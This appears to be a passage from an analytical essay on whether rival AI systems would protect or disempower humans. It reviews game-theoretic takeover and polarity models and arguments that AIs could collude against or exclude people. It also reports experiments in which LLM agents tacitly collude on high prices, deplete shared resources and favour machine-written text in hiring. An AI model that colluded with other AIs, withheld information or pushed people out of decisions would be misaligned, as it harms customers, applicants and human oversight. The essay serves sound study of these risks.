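An attack here means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Whatever the AIs do, humans get more by attacking, and the same is true for the AIs. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left to enforce it.

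Small bargains are easier to enforce. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either party could go to court if the other didn't deliver. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would. Peaceful trade is then each side's best choice if it expects the other to trade too. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack first.

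The calculation assumes that trade can continue indefinitely and that later gains count as much as early ones. If trade instead has a probability p of ending for good after each exchange, perhaps because people have nothing left to sell, the expected total is 3/p, which exceeds 5,000 only if p is below 0.06%. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented, but an attack becomes more tempting the sooner trade is expected to end.

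People might be able to sell their labor for longer than most expect. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its servers, to free itself for more valuable work. But an AI can copy itself, so its time may not be scarce in the way the lawyer's is. Salib and Goldstein also concede that if energy were the bottleneck and people needed it to survive, keeping them alive might cost more than their work was worth.

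Their model treats all AIs as a single player, which they defend by suggesting that copies of the first human-level AI might share the same goals and act as one. This assumption makes the model less useful for studying rivals. A lone AI that spares its human customers keeps all the future trade with them. One of many AIs has less reason to spare them because a competitor might seize their resources first, just as a hunter who lets an antelope go may lose it to another hunter. But AIs that profit from trading with humans might defend them. The two-player game doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

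The proposal is about preventing violence, but people can also lose resources through lawful trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs could use their property to gain power. In return for property rights, they suggest giving AIs legal duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight and not spending money on weapons or political influence. AIs could outbid people for land and electricity without breaking any of these rules.

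### Rules that leave people out

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that rival AIs might want something like law. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they use the dodo to show that property rights can stop at one's own kind. They also explain why people might be unable to join even if the AIs had no objection. If AIs came to trust one another by reading each other's code or jointly building a successor, people couldn't take part, because they couldn't propose a trustworthy design or tell an honest proposal from a rigged one.

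Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could keep power by setting up the rules in advance. Suppose the founders of a city give most of its property to mice, and its laws require the human residents to carry out the mice's decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would soon have little or no real power because the starting arrangement is unstable, though nobody could say when or how the change would come.

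The human residents wouldn't need to plot. Each official could interpret an unclear set of tracks in the way that suited him, and over the years humans would come to make the decisions. But this prediction holds only if the residents want something other than to serve the mice. People dealing with AI are also much better placed than the mice, because they can read the accounts, complain in public and hire one AI to audit another.

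Barnett disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how easily AIs could single out humans. Barnett thinks an attack on human property would alarm every other owner, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the AIs' rules would exclude humans as clearly as ours exclude hens. Much would depend on how closely the human and AI economies were connected. If people owned shares in the companies that ran the AIs, and AIs held contracts with millions of people, cancelling human claims would also disrupt much of the AIs' business. If AI-run firms traded almost entirely with one another, as in Critch's production web, they could drop people from the rules with little disruption to their own business.

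### Who talks to whom

AIs might also exclude people simply by negotiating without them. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis observes that oligarchs who hate one another still exploit the same population together. He argues that this happens because powerful rivals negotiate more often and more easily with one another than with weak parties, which gives them more chances to shape the outcome in their favour.

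In his example, two hostile industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial people. A local man offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation considers this sensible offer, but its diplomats meet their rivals several times before they next meet him. They hint at his offer to win a minor argument, which makes the rivals suspicious and the trap less useful. Eventually the rivals make a better offer than he could, and the two nations settle the matter between themselves.

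Although the title describes an alliance, the argument requires only that the stronger groups all exclude the weaker one. In the argument, neither nation trusts the other or starts out with a plan against the local people. The Berlin conference fits this account well, but the Seneca, who could talk to both empires and had something each wanted, did better while the war lasted.

A commenter on the essay argued that some AIs will probably be partly aligned, meaning that they share some human interests, and that they could unite around those interests. Misaligned AIs with random goals have little in common, but they might then have to form an opposing coalition. The commenter compared this with the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. He also said that colonial powers had mostly competed, and that outcomes varied widely, with the Cherokee faring much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis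 agreed that he hadn't answered the strongest form of the optimistic view, but asked how often colonised peoples had gained by playing rival powers against each other.

The wartime comparison is shaky, since the Soviet Union and the democracies shared an enemy but not their politics, and their alliance broke down soon after victory. But the basic idea doesn't depend on it. If several powerful AIs really want people to keep their land and their say in decisions, those AIs can represent people in every negotiation, however fast it moves. They must also be strong enough to compete with their rivals. An AI that gave up growth to protect people could fall behind, like the cautious firm that kept humans in charge.

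### Neighbours who mean no harm

Some people expect powerful AIs to get along with humans, or at least not harm them, whatever the AIs' aims. In nature, creatures with conflicting interests often live side by side. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. People look after bees because crops need pollinating, mostly avoid jellyfish, and hardly think about plankton. If such outcomes are far more common than extermination, AIs might also cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

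A supporter of this view can add that greater ability is no reason to expect more destruction, because a more capable AI could destroy people more easily but could also avoid them more easily.

The apes are a direct test of whether indifference is harmless, because the palm oil growers and miners who took their forest had no quarrel with them. Plankton are a poor comparison because people have little use for the open water they live in. A fairer sample would include only species that depend on something people want, and apes have done badly in that group. Supporters of the argument concede that indifference has harmed rainforest species, but they count these cases as a small share of relationships in nature.

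The point about ability also leaves out growth. A more capable population can use more land, energy and minerals, so it comes into contact with more of its neighbours. A village can ignore a distant forest that a city would cut down for timber. If AIs acting in parallel increased their use of electricity a hundredfold, people would have to compete with them for it, even if the AIs never chose between destroying people and avoiding them.

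Cooperation is a better hope, although it may leave humans without control over their future. Tourism helped mountain gorillas recover, but it left people in charge of the gorillas' future. Some optimists accept that AIs might domesticate people, and point out that pet cats no longer have to search for food, but humans in that position would be disempowered even if they were well fed.

### Whether the rivalry would last

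Any protection that people get from rivalry lasts only as long as the rivals do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether one superintelligent AI would defeat all the others or several would survive. In their basic model, the first capable AI attacks a later one as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if:

attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AI is 60 days behind the first, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3, the first AI is almost certain to win. If the second AI is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the first AI's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

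A single winner becomes less likely as the number of AIs grows, because the gaps between them shrink and the leader has to defeat every rival. A leader with an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals would beat them all only about a third of the time. An AI that wasn't sure it was ahead would also have more reason to defend itself than to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model because they doubt that the leader could credibly promise not to attack later.

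A world with many AIs may be better for people than a world with one dominant AI. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a takeover by a single AI gives people a 10% chance of a good outcome. With a large number of AIs, about a tenth would share those values, and people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. But similar training could mean that either all the AIs share human values or none do, and then extra AIs would add little safety. People could also become casualties in a long war among AIs.

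Rival AIs that survive don't necessarily protect anyone else. An AI can secure its own servers against attack and leave the nearest city undefended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their model is unsuited to conflict between AIs and humans. They also warn that more AI projects would make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems, and harder to find and disable them.

Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a lasting balance among many AIs is more likely than a single winner. His reasons include diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on adding hardware and the small gaps between competitors. He also thinks AIs may exchange parts of their minds directly, somewhat as bacteria exchange genes. Rivals that did this could quickly become more alike, which might make it easier for them to reach agreements, whether or not those agreements included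 people.

The best number of rival AIs depends on the danger. *The Polarity Problem* is mainly about one AI defeating the rest, and having more rivals makes that less likely. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers AIs that obey their human controllers, and offers hope only if there are few of them, such as a handful run by a few governments. If each controller had a 1% chance per year of starting a catastrophic war, the yearly risk would be about 5% with five controllers and 63% with a hundred.

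## How present AI agents treat one another and shared resources

Much of the debate about rival AIs relies on thought experiments about islands, mice and diplomats. Researchers can also run experiments with language-model agents, which are programs that let a model such as GPT or Claude choose one action after another to pursue a goal. These agents are much weaker than the AIs in the debate, and most of the experiments are simple games. Still, the experiments can show whether separate agents hold back when doing so would benefit them, and whether agents can harm outsiders without any agreement between them.

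### Harvesting a shared stock

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a game called GovSim in which five copies of one model fish the same lake for 12 months. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. The agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If they each try to take 12, they empty the lake in the third month.

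None of the 15 models tested preserved the shared resource in every run. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across three similar scenarios involving a lake, a pasture and a river. Many smaller models depleted it within the first month of every run.

Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model each managed one electricity user's supply and could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when half full. Each was told to keep its own supply going. The copies could not communicate or see one another's past choices.

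The four users together needed 11 kWh from the reserve each night. All three models preserved the reserve almost perfectly when it could regain at least that much per round, but the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could regain at most 9.17 kWh.

The agents could have prevented this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. The reserve stayed healthy under a computed plan for the whole group, and also when each user's plan was calculated to serve only its own interests but gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate, and the experiment doesn't show which. More reasoning effort helped Gemini greatly but not GPT or Grok. None of these is among the strongest current models, which might do better.

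Both games illustrate parallel action, but neither includes a third party. The agents that take too much suffer for it later, so learning to sustain the stock would solve only their own problem. Poor planning also isn't evidence of how agents would treat someone they could harm without hurting themselves.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case outside the laboratory in which competing programs harmed outsiders. Crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, were competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites. They sent so many requests that some of the sites went down. Nobody intended this, but it harmed the sites' owners and visitors.

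### What helps agents cooperate

In GovSim, communication between agents reduced overuse of the shared resource by 21%, and most of the conversation was negotiation. Agents also did significantly better when their instructions spelled out what would happen if everyone took too much. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt gave them the exact amount above which the stock would shrink. Some of the failures were therefore probably mistakes in working out consequences and had little to do with greed.

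Cooperation was fragile. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. In some runs, the other four agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Copies of one model can also get in one another's way because they reason alike. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies collect coloured balls without communicating. If both went for the same ball, neither got it. With identical instructions and no randomness, the copies never finished the task because they both changed their plans in the same way after each collision. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference by itself.

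The solution was to have each copy work out a division of labour from the scene and its own label. In GovSim, again without communication, this method raised the total harvest to 400, compared with 207 when the agents tried to predict one another. So copies with the same goal don't automatically behave like a single agent, but changing only their instructions brought them much closer to doing so. People therefore shouldn't rely on AIs being bad at coordinating.

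Greater ability doesn't reliably produce cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a task in which agents lost nothing by helping others and were all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Kokotajlo may still be right that future AIs will coordinate far better than people, but these results suggest that developers would have to work to achieve that.

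### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents often manage to avoid undercutting each other, at their customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents sell competing products for 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the rival was a computer. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw both prices after every period.

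Under the experiment's demand formula, a product that costs 1 to make would sell for about 1.47 if the two firms competed and about 1.92 if one company owned both. Each seller would earn about 34 per period at the higher price and 22 at the lower one. But a seller that cut its price to 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41, at least until the rival reacted.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4, nevertheless settled on prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment in the winter of 2023–24, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions stressed profit, total profits came close to what a single owner would have earned. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also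 hold with GPT-5.2 and when the firms use different kinds of pricing algorithm.

The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several periods. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues reset the runs and replaced an agent's notes with such a sentence, the agent set substantially higher prices than before. In another experiment, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several goods divided the market between them, also without being told to or communicating directly.

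These agents act in parallel, like petrol stations along one road, but on price they come close to being a bloc. This matters for the premise about bargaining because customers, like the Seneca, rely on rivals bidding against each other. The experiments show that rivals can stop doing so even when none has defeated the others and they have made no agreement. Still, customers who pay too much are not displaced, since they have money that the sellers want and can buy less.

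The outcome depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most older learning algorithms end up pricing near cost in such a market. Language-model agents that saw the rival's past prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Other agents worked from a summary of past results and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices fell towards cost. A regulator could perhaps use this finding, but firms choose the set-up, and they profit from high prices.

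The laboratory markets had only two sellers and stable rules, whereas real markets attract new competitors and large buyers can negotiate. The results probably apply best to firms that post prices their rivals can see. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Applying the results to states is less justified, because states seldom see one another's moves so clearly or repeat one decision hundreds of times.

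### A shared taste for machine-written text

AI systems might also put people at a disadvantage without reacting to one another. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between a person's description and a model's description of the same thing. The researchers used 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders. Human judges made some of the same choices without knowing who had written each description.

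| Machine-written text | Models chose it | Human judges chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4, paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4, film summaries | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, paper abstracts | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5, film summaries | 56% | 57% |

The human figures are rough because there were only 13 human judges, all research assistants, but the gap for products is too large to dismiss. If a seller wrote her own advertisement, these models would choose her product over an equal one described by GPT-4 only about 11% of the time.

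If each model favoured only its own writing, a seller who writes her own text might do better with some shoppers' assistants than with others. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by re-analysing 21,828 of the models' choices. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected without such a bias, a difference within the margin of error. They seem to favour machine-written text in general, so the seller would face much the same disadvantage with every assistant.

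*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones 67–82% of the time. It estimated that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) compared eleven models as writers and nine as evaluators, and found that the evaluators favoured some models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which AI product she can afford.

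The choice experiments did not label any text as machine-written. Yu (2025) suggests in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models may not be responding to AI authorship itself. If they are responding to style, a person can get the same advantage by having a chatbot rewrite her text. The bias would then amount to what Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax", the price of access to a good model. They also describe a more speculative possibility, that the bias could gradually push people out of the economy. That would require AI agents that trade on their own account and that ordinary people can't use.

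Some models also favour people, at least when asked directly. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. But when they had to choose whose predictions to rely on, they tended to pick the algorithm, even when the human had done better. Smaller models were more likely to do this.

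Models that share a bias can act in parallel without any contact. If many firms let such models choose their suppliers, the effect could resemble a shared exclusion of people, even though nobody had written a rule against them. The risk is greatest in routine decisions that nobody checks, such as the initial screening of job applications. A firm that kept losing good applicants would have some reason to correct the bias. A government office that screened grant applications this way might have less, because the applicants can't apply elsewhere.

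### Whether uncooperative systems are weeded out

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue against the optimistic view that such behaviour will end as users abandon uncooperative AI systems, regulators reject them, or more cooperative systems replace them. They agree that competition can favour cooperation, but only when partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheating, and when all this works before the damage builds up. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind another company.

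Willis and colleagues simulated what happens when users drop assistants that earn them too little. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or cooperative. Each of 512 simulated users played one strategy in random groups, and tended to switch to another user's model and instructions if that user had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is total earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

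| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a fund that everyone shares | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a common stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the large groups, users mostly dropped the cooperative assistants because selfish ones earned more. Cooperation had a better chance in small groups. If half of all users cooperate, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of cooperators, while a group of 64 almost never does. An all-cooperator group may do well enough for others to copy it.

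The simulation leaves out reputations, punishment, regulators and user loyalty, so it shows a risk but doesn't predict what real users will do. It also offers some hope for agreements among the few states and companies that lead in AI, since their number is closer to that of the groups of four. Unlike the simulated agents, they also know who the others are and can talk to each other.

Users have a reason to drop an assistant that serves them badly, but not one that serves them well at someone else's expense. A shop has no reason to replace a pricing agent that keeps its prices high, and its customers never chose the agent. In such cases the optimist has to rely on regulators, but these agents make no agreement that competition law could punish. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, has still warned companies that blaming the model will not count as complying with the law.
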